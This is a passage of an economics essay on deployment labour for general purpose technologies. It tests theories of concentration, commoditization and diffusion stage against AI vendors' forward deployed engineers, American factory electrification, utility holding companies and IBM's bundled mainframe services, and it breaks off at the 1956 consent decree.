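# What deployment labour reveals about how far a general purpose technology has spread, and who will profit from it

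## Deployment labour, diffusion stages and the predictions to be tested

A general purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention by its users. Electric power and the computer are the standard examples. Such a technology is rarely worth its price to a customer until someone has installed it, connected it to the customer's existing systems, built the missing pieces, reorganised the work around it and trained the staff. This work is called deployment labour. The technology's seller can do it, as can the customer's own employees or a systems integrator, which is a firm that installs and connects other companies' technology.

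Electricity and software have a reputation for needing little deployment labour. A utility adds a household by adding a meter, and a software company can sell one more copy at almost no cost. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, drew on that reputation in March 2026 when he described a future in which people buy intelligence on a meter, like electricity or water (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). Yet in June Amazon announced a $1 billion organization of forward deployed engineers, who work for a software vendor but inside a customer's organization, building systems on the vendor's product. By July OpenAI's own deployment arm was making its second acquisition since May, according to *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026). *Forward deployed engineers* (Nazarova, 2026), a post on the blog of a firm that sells engineering services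 of this kind, counted more than 7,300 US postings for the job in the first nine months of the year.

A company that hopes to charge for usage might still send people to the customer's office for any of three reasons. The product may be so new that nobody else can make it work. The company may want to tie customers down before rivals reach them. Or competing products may have become so similar that sellers can still make money only from the work around them. These explanations imply different futures for the sellers and different speeds at which everyone else puts the technology to use.

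### Stages of diffusion and shapes of markets

A technology's diffusion stage is how far it has moved from first trials to routine use. It depends on both the share of potential users who have adopted the technology and how much they use it, which can differ widely. If 60 of 100 firms have adopted a tool and each uses it for 2% of the work it could do, adoption is 60% but actual use is 1.2% of its potential.

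Bresnahan (2002), in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge*, divided the adoption of new technologies for large-scale business computing into three phases. In the first, the technology is not good enough to support the new applications. In the second, technologists release something that is, and early adopters typically spend half a decade struggling to change their products and organizations around it. In the third, later adopters follow over perhaps another half decade. They have an easier time because consultants, integrators and staff who change jobs bring along what the early adopters learned. These durations come from corporate computing and may not hold for other technologies, but the sequence is still useful because it ties each stage to a different obstacle. Bresnahan adds that many technologies fizzle before users invest much in them.

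Concentration is the share of a market's sales held by its few largest sellers. Commoditization is the process by which rival products become interchangeable, so that sellers compete mainly on price. A market can be both concentrated and commoditized, though people often treat the two as opposites. Three sellers can hold 90% of a market between them and still undercut one another almost to cost. It also matters which market is meant, because sales of a technology may concentrate while installation stays open to thousands of small firms, or the other way round.

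### Measuring deployment labour

Deployment labour intensity is the amount of deployment labour per unit of the technology sold. Three measures of it are practical. The first is services as a share of the vendor's revenue, which an outsider can often find in published accounts. The second is implementation spending per dollar of product, counting all labour, including the customer's own. The third is the number of engineer-days worked between purchase and live use.

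A hypothetical insurer pays an AI vendor $2 million for a year's use of a model to handle claims. Getting the system live takes 3,000 engineer-days, of which the vendor's engineers work 500, an integrator's 1,000 and the insurer's own staff 1,500. If every day costs $2,000, whoever works it, the labour costs $6 million, of which $1 million goes to the vendor.

The vendor collects $3 million from this customer, $2 million for the product and $1 million for services, so services make up 33% of its revenue. Implementation spending is $6 million, or $3 for each dollar spent on the product. The third measure is the amount of labour, 3,000 engineer-days. The vendor share is a separate measure of how much of that labour the vendor supplies, which here is 500 days, or 17%.

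The table shows variations on the example. In the last row, a second insurer buys the same product some years later, when the job has shrunk to 600 engineer-days.

| Case | Engineer-days to live use | Implementation spending per product dollar | Services as share of vendor revenue | Vendor share of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer, work divided | 3,000 | $3.00 | 33% | 17% |
| First insurer, vendor does everything | 3,000 | $3.00 | 75% | 100% |
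| First insurer, vendor does nothing | 3,000 | $3.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Later insurer, vendor does everything | 600 | $0.60 | 38% | 100% |

Between the first row and the last, the labour needed falls by four-fifths while the services share of the vendor's revenue rises. An analyst with only the vendor's accounts would conclude that the technology had become harder to install. In the first three rows, the services share ranges from zero to 75% while the customer's burden stays the same. A theory about total labour is therefore not evidence about the vendor share. Total labour bears on how hard the technology is to use, and so on how fast it can spread, while the vendor share bears on who learns from the work, who is paid for it and whom the customer comes to depend on.

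Quartz (2026) reported that engagements in Amazon's programme last roughly 45 days and involve five or six engineers. If the teams work five-day weeks, that comes to between 160 and 190 vendor engineer-days per engagement, not counting work by the customer's own staff. *Introducing Forward Deployed Engineering for Partners* (Pinapala) explains that Amazon has since extended the programme to consulting partners, whose engineers it credentials. Each engagement a partner takes over lowers the vendor's share of deployment labour but may leave the total unchanged.

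Pricing further distorts services revenue as a measure of deployment labour. According to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026), Amazon charges fixed prices for outcomes instead of billing hours, and part of the investment goes on cash, credits and allocations to partners. If the invented vendor gave away its 500 days to win the account, its services revenue would drop to zero even though its engineers did the same work. The services share also depends on how fast a vendor is growing. If a vendor had ten customers like the insurer, services would make up about 5% of its revenue with only one customer in its installation year, and 33% with all ten.

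Spending per product dollar depends on the product's price as well as the amount of labour. If the price of the model halves, the insurer's ratio doubles from $3 to $6, though nobody works an extra hour. At the original price, dividing the same labour spending by five years of product bills lowers the ratio to 60 cents. Comparisons between technologies therefore need a common period, and engineer-days are the safer measure when product prices are falling fast. Engineer-days can also mislead if software takes over the installation work, because the resulting drop could come at any stage of diffusion. Google says its AI can automate some of what forward deployed engineers do, according to The Information's *Google Says Its AI Can Do the Work of Forward Deployed Engineers*.

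### Users' invention as the bottleneck

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) gives the best-developed reason to expect heavy deployment labour. It starts from the premise that a general purpose technology opens opportunities but does not provide finished solutions. In the model, a using industry earns R(z, T), where z is the quality of the technology and T is how much the industry invents around it. The central assumption is that z and T are complements, so a better technology raises the return on the user's own invention, and more invention by users raises the return on improving the technology.

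Both sides then tend to invest too little. The seller captures only part of the value that a higher z creates for users. A user who invents an application enlarges the market for the technology, which encourages improvements that benefit every other industry that uses it, but the user receives nothing from those industries. Each side would invest more if it could count on the other to invest.

Greenstein and Bresnahan (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, called the users' half of this "co-invention" and warned that it can become a bottleneck in technical progress. Co-invention includes programming, but a firm also has to work out what the system is for, and then whose job changes.

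Bresnahan later roughly estimated these costs. Buyers of information technology spend between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude more on technical invention than sellers do, and inventing the business side costs more than all the technical invention combined, by a similar factor. For every dollar sellers spend on invention, buyers therefore spend about $3 to $10 on technical work and roughly $13 to $110 on business redesign. These ranges are very wide, and the costs of invention only partly overlap with deployment labour. Still, sellers account for at most about 6% of the total, so vendors' engineers are probably a small part of the labour that a new computing technology requires.

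On diffusion, the argument implies fairly clearly that labour per customer should be heavy in Bresnahan's second phase and lighter in the third, as knowledge spreads. He describes a one-way spillover from early adopters to late ones, which gives everyone a reason to let others go first, and he sees few institutions that could correct this. A vendor or an integrator that works for the first customers and carries the lessons to the next might do so, and the theory favours neither.

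Labour per customer may not decline. If every insurer processes claims differently, installers learn little from the tenth installation that they can use in the eleventh. The order in which customers adopt the technology also matters. Bresnahan reports that in one change of corporate computing systems, the firms with the smallest adjustment costs moved first, not those with the most to gain. Where that happens, the hard customers come last, and average labour per customer could hold steady or rise as the technology spreads.

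### Who does the work as a market grows

Co-invention explains why the labour exists but not who supplies it. Stigler (1951) addressed that question in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* by treating a firm as a set of separate functions, each with its own cost curve. Some functions become cheaper per unit as volume grows, so a firm would rather buy them from a specialist serving many firms. A small industry has too little demand to keep such a specialist in business, so each firm performs these functions itself.

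Once the industry is large enough to support a specialist, one sets up and the original firms hand over the function. The specialist begins as a monopolist, but a weak one, because it cannot charge more than it would cost its customers to do the work themselves. As the industry grows further, competitors enter. Stigler thought that industries tend to follow this course over their whole lives, and that when they decline, the surviving firms take functions back because there is too little business to support the specialists. His account of young industries nearly describes forward deployed engineers. He wrote that such industries must solve the technical problems in using their products and "cannot wait for potential users to overcome them."

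Cotton textile machinery was his main illustration. Each mill at first built a machine shop to make and repair its own machines. The shops grew into a separate industry, which for a time also designed cotton mills and sold directly, but gave up both as the trade matured. Designing the mills that would house its machines was deployment labour supplied by the vendor.

His statistical evidence is weaker. In a list of American manufacturing companies with several plants, 13.0% had plants that supplied one another in 1919, and 10.0% did in 1937. Stigler conceded that companies with several plants had probably grown in relative importance, so integrated firms might have produced a larger share of output by 1937. Later theorists found that his argument depends on certain conditions. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirmed it in a model with free entry and competing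 firms, but got a different result when entry into the specialist's market was restricted. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, showed that coordination failures can prevent an efficient handover to specialists and that incumbents can exploit these failures.

Stigler listed reasons for keeping a function in-house that are unrelated to an industry's age. A firm can charge different customers different prices only at stages where it operates. The Aluminum Company of America had to make cable itself in order to sell aluminium cheaply enough to compete with copper there while keeping its price high in other markets. Integration may also deter entrants, who must then master several businesses at once. A vendor with a large engineering force in a mature market could have either motive, so a high vendor share of deployment labour is weaker evidence of an early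 stage than a high total amount of it.

### Scarce skills and captured customers

Whether the labour makes anyone rich is a separate question. Teece (1986), in *Profiting from technological innovation*, asked why firms that innovate often earn little from it while customers and imitators do well. He explained this through complementary assets, the other things a customer needs before the innovation is useful, such as distribution, manufacturing, training and repair. If rivals can easily copy the innovation, profit tends to go to whoever controls the scarce complementary assets.

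Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of earlier work, sorts complementary assets by how closely they and the innovation depend on each other. Generic assets serve many purposes, like the ordinary factory equipment that makes running shoes. Specialized assets either depend on the innovation or are needed by it, but not both. Cospecialized assets and the innovation depend on each other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the workshops able to repair it did. A firm can rent generic assets on fair terms. The other two kinds require investments that are worthless if the relationship fails, and their owners can drive a hard bargain.

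In the early CAT scanner business, the ability to train hospitals and service the machines mattered more than technology that rivals could copy. The British company EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. It was far more advanced than what hospitals were used to, and they needed heavy training and servicing to run it. EMI had no organization to provide this support and was slow to see that it needed one. General Electric and Technicare, which already had training and service capabilities, copied the scanner's essential features. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and was out of the business by its eighth year.

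Applied to deployment engineers, the framework gives opposite answers depending on how scarce their skill is and how closely it is tied to one product. If only the vendor's people can make the product work and training more takes years, the vendor owns the bottleneck and should profit even if the product is easy to copy. If any competent integrator can learn the job in a few months, the skill is generic and protects nobody's profits, and if the product is also easy to copy, most of the gain goes to users through competition. Integrators may also hold something scarce of their own, such as long knowledge of how insurers settle claims, in which case the profit goes to them.

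Teece gives a reason for sending engineers to customers that does not depend on what the firm owns. Before a market settles on a dominant design, a standard form that most buyers accept, an innovator without strong legal protection has to stay close to users so that their needs can shape the product. Once the market settles, competition shifts towards price. Engineers on site may therefore be a way of finding the dominant design, and their numbers would fall once it was established, whichever firm's design it was.

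Switching costs are the most direct way that deployment labour creates market power. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces them to investments that are specific to the current seller and that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. Only some deployment labour fits this description. Suppose 2,400 of the insurer's 3,000 engineer-days went into cleaning data, redesigning the claims process and training staff, all of which would survive a change of vendor. The other 600 went into connections that work with only one product, and redoing them for a new vendor would cost $1.2 million. Over a three-year contract, the current vendor could therefore charge up to $400,000 a year more than an equally good rival, a premium of 20%, before the insurer gained by switching. If all 3,000 days were specific to the vendor, switching would cost $6 million and the premium could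 reach 100%.

The size of the premium depends on how much of the work is specific, not on who did it. An integrator can tie a customer to a vendor as firmly as the vendor's own staff can. A vendor's engineers may have more reason to build in ways that do not transfer, but a customer who foresees this can insist on standard connections or use several suppliers at once (multi-homing). A rival can also offer to pay the customer's switching costs.

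Sellers who expect to earn a premium later will compete for customers now by offering low introductory prices or, plausibly, free engineers. Klemperer calls this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models, the early discount exactly offsets the later premium, so sellers gain nothing overall. In most models, however, switching costs raise profits. When Klemperer wrote, he saw little convincing evidence of this from real markets and only limited support from laboratory experiments.

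Profits can rise without concentration rising. A seller that must charge old and new customers the same price, and that has many old ones, does best to keep the price high and profit from them. New customers go elsewhere, and large market shares tend to shrink. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) note in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs therefore hamper a newcomer that needs to take existing customers on a large scale, but can help a small one that only wants new customers. This argument depends on the seller charging a single price. Large organizations usually negotiate their own terms, so a vendor can offer new accounts low prices while charging existing ones more, which weakens the tendency of large shares to shrink.

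### Four rival predictions

These arguments support four incompatible readings of a market in which vendors supply a great deal of deployment labour.

The first prediction is that heavy deployment labour by vendors will lead to a concentrated market. Vendors' engineers learn things on site that rivals cannot learn from outside, and they leave behind systems that are costly to replace. If this is right, the vendors that supplied the most labour early on should hold larger market shares ten or fifteen years later while charging well above cost, and the customers they equipped should rarely leave. It would count against the prediction if early leaders that had supplied a lot of labour lost their customers to later entrants.

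The second reading is that heavy vendor labour is an early sign of commoditization. The vendor sends people because the product is not distinctive enough to keep customers on its own, and the skill that makes it useful soon spreads to others. Product prices should then fall towards cost, with profit passing to users and to integrators that hold scarce knowledge. The prediction fails if product margins stay high after integrators have taken over the work.

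On the third reading, deployment labour is a sign only that a technology is at an early stage. Bresnahan's later adopters and Stigler's specialists both fit this reading. Engineer-days per customer and the vendor share should both fall as use spreads and deepens, whether or not the market ends up concentrated. A technology that reached routine use while each new customer still needed as much labour as the first would count against this reading, as would one that spread widely with hardly any vendor labour at the start.

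The last is that vendor labour is uninformative by itself. Its amount may reflect how complicated the customers are, how the vendor prefers to bill, or how cheap capital was that year. The structure of the market depends on other things, such as economies of scale, patents, or the advantage of using what everyone else uses. High and low vendor labour should then both precede every kind of outcome, with no pattern once those other causes are taken into account. This is the hardest of the four to rule out with a handful of historical cases, since a few markets can show a pattern by chance.

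## Electrification of American factories and the firms that engineered it

Electric power is a useful first test of these predictions because it required extensive engineering inside customers' buildings and the markets around it differed greatly in structure. Thomas Edison began selling electricity as a commodity in 1882. American factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, and by 1929 electric motors made up 78% of their capacity to drive machinery.

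### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Until late in the nineteenth century, most factories ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the period to trace how electricity replaced this system in three steps.

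At first, factories replaced the engine with a large electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Only the power source needed re-engineering, and the main benefit was that a mill could draw power from a distant river or a small workshop could do without a boiler. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) cites an 1891 lecture in which Louis Bell gave the usual charge for running motors as $6 per horsepower per month. At that price, the wages of a man tending a small steam engine would pay for five horsepower. Large engines were still cheaper than motors for factories that needed a lot of power.

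Group drive, which spread from the 1890s, gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. Engineers had to decide which machines to group, and some also redesigned the building. The Keating Wheel Company's factory of 1897 had shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward with line shafts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but this saved little money because the energy for driving machines was about 0.5% to 3% of production costs.

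With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Engineers could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. They also had to redesign the machine tools, which manufacturers had built to take a belt. The motors were expensive because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a single motor driving the same group.

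The US Government Printing Office compared unit drive with group drive on 13 presses. Unit drive used 12% less energy per impression when all 13 ran and about 40% less when only five ran. The office also reported a 15% rise in output, worth $45,000, which was far more than the power savings. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, said that electric driving often raised a factory's output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and the factories that reported results at engineering meetings were probably not typical.

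The table shows electric motors' share of the horsepower available to drive machinery and the share of motor capacity that ran on electricity bought from a utility. Both come from the census-based figures in Devine's 1982 study.

| Year | Motors' share of factory drive capacity | Share of motor capacity on purchased power |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | not recorded |
| 1899 | 5% | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% |
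| 1919 | 53% | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% |
| 1939 | 86% | 64% |

These figures measure installed capacity, not work done. A factory that changed from group to unit drive could increase its motor horsepower several times without using more power, so the later figures probably overstate how much of the work motors did. The figures also do not distinguish a motor that drove a single lathe from one that turned an old line shaft. Devine infers from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War.

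### Who did the engineering

Equipment makers' salesmen did some of the design work. In 1893 a textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, wanted power from a nearby river. Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske proposed large motors to turn the mill's line shafts. S. B. Paine of General Electric proposed seventeen smaller motors mounted on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. His design would reduce dirt, save floor space and avoid the sparking that made direct-current motors dangerous in a room full of lint. The mill accepted his bid, although it was the most expensive.

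Utilities, by contrast, supplied engineers to sell more electricity. Their generators served lighting customers at night and had spare capacity by day, so factory motors brought in revenue at little extra cost. In 1905 Detroit Edison announced that it would lend manufacturers motors and provide the engineering and installation free, and it recovered the cost through electricity sales. Sarah Sheridan, its head of sales, used engineers to sell a complete service that included higher productivity.

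Factories' own staff also did much of the work. In 1909, 64% of factory motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, and their employees had to keep the generating plants running. The printing office, for example, had a chief electrician, W. H. Tapley, who supplied its figures. Consulting engineers such as Stone & Webster, founded in Boston in 1889, designed power stations and industrial plants, while local electrical contractors wired buildings. Engineers from all these groups compared results at society meetings and in trade journals, so much of what they learned on one site soon became public.

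Machine builders gradually took over part of the job. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their product lines for unit drive. When a lathe arrived with its motor attached, the customer no longer needed an engineer to fit one. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend, so this change took more than two decades.

No national figures appear to survive for the engineers who electrified factories, the days they worked or what they cost. The statistics cover horsepower, and Devine notes that nobody collected comprehensive data even on which drive systems factories used. Deployment labour intensity and the vendor share therefore cannot be calculated. The order in which designs were adopted suggests, however, that labour per factory was greater later than at the start. Replacing an engine with a motor changed little else, whereas unit drive could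 require a new building, and it became common only when motors already supplied about half of factory power. If so, heavy deployment labour was not a sign that electrification was at an early stage, at least as measured by the share of factory power that was electric.

### Four markets with different structures

The market for heavy equipment, such as generators, turbines and transformers, was concentrated almost from the start. General Electric was formed in 1892 by a merger between Edison's company and Thomson-Houston, a major rival. In 1896 it agreed to share patents with Westinghouse, with 62.5% of the business under those patents assigned to General Electric and 37.5% to Westinghouse. The agreement ended in 1911, but few other companies built large turbines, which were costly to develop. In 1961 a federal court fined 29 manufacturers, including both leaders, for fixing prices and rigging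 bids on electrical equipment. The leaders had kept their position for decades, but their products were similar enough that price competition was a serious threat.

The market for small motors was more open to competition. Westinghouse held Nikola Tesla's patents on the alternating-current induction motor, but the main ones expired in 1905. Companies such as Emerson, Wagner and Lincoln Electric competed with the two leaders. The induction motor was simpler and cheaper than a direct-current motor, and as factories bought more specialized machines, they had less need for motors that ran at many speeds. One engineer observed in 1904 that such factories could use standard or nearly standard equipment.

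If vendors' engineering had caused concentration, the market for small motors should have been at least as concentrated as the market for turbines, because motors were what salesmen had to fit into each customer's production. It seems to have been less concentrated, although comparable market shares for motors are lacking. This is partly because manufacturers could easily change suppliers. A manufacturer that had rearranged its factory around unit drive could buy its next motor from any company that made the right size for its electric current. Most of the deployment labour had gone into changing the building and the order of the work, and those changes would have remained useful with another supplier's motors.

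Electricity supply became a set of local monopolies. Larger steam turbines cost less per unit of capacity, and alternating current let one station serve a wide area. A second set of wires along the same street would have been wasteful, and in 1907 states began to regulate utilities as territorial monopolies. According to Devine, utilities owned 47% of the country's generating capacity in 1912 and 77% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that political changes largely freed utilities from regulation by town governments, which allowed them to build regional networks.

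Free engineering helped utilities fill their large new stations, and Devine credits the utilities with an important part in spreading unit drive during the 1910s. Economies of scale had already made an extra customer worth the expense. The utilities had less success with factories that already had generators. In 1939 manufacturers still generated the electricity for more than a third of factory motor capacity, so a large customer could often refuse a high price even though only one utility served its town.

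Engineering services needed little capital, and many firms sold them, from national consultants to local contractors. The work itself does not seem to have favoured a few large sellers. The business became concentrated mainly where the firm selling the engineering also controlled the customer.

### Holding companies that sold engineering to their own utilities

Several electricity holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in other companies, grew out of engineering or equipment sales. General Electric set up Electric Bond and Share in 1905, partly to manage and finance small utilities that had paid for equipment with their own securities. Stone & Webster moved from advising utilities to managing them and investing in them. Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, merged small utilities around Chicago and then built a group that covered much of the country before it collapsed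 in 1932. By then, eight holding companies controlled about three-quarters of the privately owned industry.

These groups provided a real service. A small-town utility could not employ its own turbine specialists or easily borrow in New York, and a central staff could spread both costs over dozens of companies. The groups resembled Stigler's specialist, except that their customers could not choose another one.

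The arrangement invited overcharging. In a hypothetical case, a holding company has voting control of a utility but owns only 20% of its equity. It charges the utility $1 million for engineering that costs $400,000 to provide, making a profit of $600,000. If the utility absorbs the overcharge, the holding company loses $120,000 through its shares but still gains $480,000 at the other shareholders' expense. If the state regulator accepts the fee as a legitimate cost, the utility can recover it from its customers and the holding company keeps the whole $600,000. State regulators generally had no authority over a holding company in another state and could not easily see what the work had cost.

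In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission to investigate utility holding companies. Over the next seven years the commission documented service fees far above cost, inflated asset values, and layers of companies that let owners control a very large investment with a small one. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Section 13 barred holding companies from selling services to their own utilities and required affiliated service companies to work at cost. Section 11 required most groups to shrink to a single connected system, a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission enforced over the following two decades.

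The Act provides a rough test of the services' effects. It ended the profit on engineering for affiliated utilities and broke up the national groups, but the utilities remained monopolies in their own territories, so deployment labour had not created those monopolies. Deployment labour may well have helped concentrate ownership, because each utility a group acquired became another captive buyer of engineering. The Act's effects do not show whether it did, since the Act restricted ownership and service fees at the same time.

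### Why the gains took forty years

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification famous among economists with a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In a passage that Triplett (1998) quotes, David argued that electrification had no effect on manufacturing productivity growth before the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. By the early 1920s, only slightly more than half of factory drive capacity was electric.

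One reason for the delay, as David and Wright explain, was that replacing a serviceable plant designed for steam was unprofitable. Companies added motors but kept the old layout, so they paid for new equipment without getting the benefits of reorganization. Cheap purchased power became widely available only after about 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then let companies build factories around unit drive, often on a single storey with machines arranged in the order of the work. This reorganization was co-invention, and it came after most of the electrical problems had been solved.

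Arithmetic adds to the delay. Suppose a new method cuts unit costs by a fraction s, and D is the share of production that uses it. Average cost is then 1 − sD of its old level, and it falls at the rate sD′ / (1 − sD), where D′ is how fast D is rising. On a symmetrical S-shaped adoption curve, D′ peaks when D reaches 50%. Because the denominator shrinks as D rises, costs fall fastest slightly later, at about 54% adoption if s is 30%. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites the general result that the largest effect on productivity growth comes after the halfway point.

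The national figures fit this account. Manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour combined grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and capital productivity rose most where electrification advanced most. David and Wright credit changes in the labour market as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to other prices after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganize work at the same time as unit drive made it easier.

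*Diffusion of general-purpose technologies* (Goldfarb, 2005) attributes the delay to unsolved technical problems. Goldfarb identified when workable electric solutions to these problems appeared in urban transit, printing and paper making, and compared adoption before and after. Adoption was generally rapid once a solution existed, which counts against explanations based on users' costs of adapting or the slow spread of information. Early adoption in printing is consistent with this, as printers and publishers had more than a quarter of factory motor capacity in 1889. However, three industries cannot establish the pattern for all of manufacturing, and buying a motor is easier than rebuilding a factory around one.

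If Goldfarb is right, most of the deployment labour goes into solving each industry's problem once, and later customers need much less help. In David's account, every old factory has to be rethought, so the labour continues for as long as old factories remain. Who is right may depend on whether a company wanted only a new source of power or a new way of working.

More recent work questions whether the gains were slow. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) found that electricity raised labour productivity quickly and that the gains lasted. It used data on industries within counties from 1890 to 1940, and compared them by how much energy the industry had used before electricity and how close the county was to an early hydroelectric plant. An energy-intensive industry near a plant should have gained more from electricity than either a less energy-intensive industry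 in the same county or the same industry far from a plant. An earlier version, *New Technologies, Productivity, and Jobs* (2020), used cities instead of counties and reached the same conclusion.

The design is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a national trend, provided that counties near dams had no other advantages that particularly helped energy-intensive industries. It also shows that organizational change and more capital per worker soon followed electrification. Productivity rose without any increase in employment where firms had been large, while places with small firms gained both output and jobs.

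Adopters can gain quickly while national growth stays slow if few factories adopt at first. The results on capital are also easier to reconcile than they look, because in Devine's indexes capital per hour of labour rose by about 13% between 1919 and 1929 while output per unit of capital rose by 52%. The newer research does, however, weaken the idea that a typical factory had to wait decades after electrifying to benefit.

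*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also found large gains. It points to finance and infrastructure as reasons many manufacturers still did not adopt electricity. A factory could not use a visiting engineer's advice without a power line nearby, or buy the motors without credit. Detroit Edison's offer dealt with both obstacles, since the company lent the motors and already had the line.

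### The analogy with computers

David used electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity growth in the late 1980s. Triplett doubted that electricity was an instructive comparison. He objected, among other things, that computing power had become cheaper much faster than electricity ever did, so the timing of one should reveal little about the other.

David replied with one estimate that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, against 7.0% a year for electric power between 1899 and 1948. He recognized that these periods were poorly matched and looked for an equally early stage of electrification. Between 1892 and 1902, however, the price of power fell by only 1.3% a year, which supports Triplett. It then fell by 6.8% a year over the following decade and by 10% a year between 1912 and 1920. Triplett also argued that the computer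 estimate understated the fall in price because it missed improvements in software. David answered that newer software used up much of the extra processing power.

David's comparison of the speed of adoption is less secure. He calculated that computers' share of the services provided by business equipment grew by 26.4% a year between 1979 and 1997, and that "secondary" motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year between 1899 and 1914. The computer figure relies on an extrapolation from 1992. David uses secondary motors to represent unit drive, but in Devine's tables the term means motors that ran on a factory's own electricity, whether they drove one machine or many. The capacity of those motors grew by about 20% a year, so their share of a growing total cannot have grown by 26%. David may have used a different definition, but the close match between the two growth rates deserves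 little weight.

Others have questioned whether the two technologies are comparable in importance. CFA Institute's *Does the New Economy Measure Up to the Great Inventions* (2001) summarizes the economist Robert Gordon's argument that computers ran into diminishing returns and did not transform daily life as electricity had. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) found that electricity was more broadly adopted, but that information technology seemed more revolutionary and was accompanied by a deeper productivity slowdown.

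David himself warned against using the dynamo's history to predict how quickly other technologies will spread, and Britain's experience supports him. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after American utilities had built their regional networks, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. They could adopt methods that American engineers had spent decades working out, and public policy had given them a different electricity supply industry. Productivity in British manufacturing also accelerated, but much less than in the United States, so copying the equipment did not bring all of the gains.

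## IBM mainframes and the engineers included in the rental price

Mainframes were the large computers that handled payrolls, bank accounts and airline bookings from the 1950s onwards, and IBM supplied most of them. IBM included its engineers' work in the price of the machine until 1970, then began to charge separately for much of it. This change makes mainframes a more direct test than factory motors. If the included help had been keeping customers with IBM, its market share should have fallen once they had to pay extra for it.

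### What the rent paid for

In the 1960s most customers rented their computers by the month. IBM's rental price also covered repairs, programs, courses and help with designing applications. Burton Grad, who worked at IBM from 1960 to 1978, explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007) that this policy came from the company's punched-card machines, which people programmed by plugging wires into boards. If a customer could not wire the board, IBM's staff did it.

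Field engineers maintained and repaired the machines. Systems engineers helped the customer plan what the computer would do and often wrote programs. Instructors taught the customer's staff. Programmers in IBM's laboratories wrote the operating systems, the software that controls a computer's basic functions.

Grad estimated that building a machine cost 5% to 10% of its price, and that marketing, which included sales staff, systems engineers and field engineers, cost about 20%. Because the marketing figure also covers selling, IBM's deployment labour must have cost less than about 20 cents per dollar of rent, not counting the customer's own programmers. Grad was recalling these figures almost forty years later, so they are only a rough guide.

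Very little of this labour would have appeared in IBM's accounts as services revenue, because the company did not charge for it separately. IBM's count of its programmers also left out much of it. Watts Humphrey, who had run IBM's software development, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 14* that programmers made up less than 3% of the staff in about 1967. IBM then had about 220,000 employees, so it counted at most about 6,600 programmers. But Hugh Williams, a technical adviser to IBM executives, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) that systems engineers working with customers did most of the programming.

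Work at customers' sites also gave IBM its most successful software products. Its engineers developed CICS, which lets many people use a mainframe for transactions at the same time, with the Chicago electric utility Commonwealth Edison, and IMS, which manages databases, with the aerospace company Rockwell. IBM's product divisions showed no interest in either program at first, and the sales division took them on instead. Learning of this kind should give a vendor with engineers on site an advantage over its rivals.

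The engineers were much less successful at reorganizing customers' work. Around 1960, Grad's team devised a method for redesigning the whole flow of a company's paperwork, from order to delivery, and IBM used it in 10 to 15 studies. Customers adopted parts of the proposals, but most would not break down the barriers between departments. IBM's branch staff also had little enthusiasm because they were busy placing more machines. Free help could therefore speed up the technical part of co-invention, but customers still had to reorganize their own work.

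### The 1956 decree and the decision to unbundle

The US government sued IBM in 1952, mainly over its dominance of punched-card machines. IBM settled four years later by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The decree, in the Department of Justice's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them. For ten years, IBM also had to let customers end a standard lease after one year, with three months' notice.

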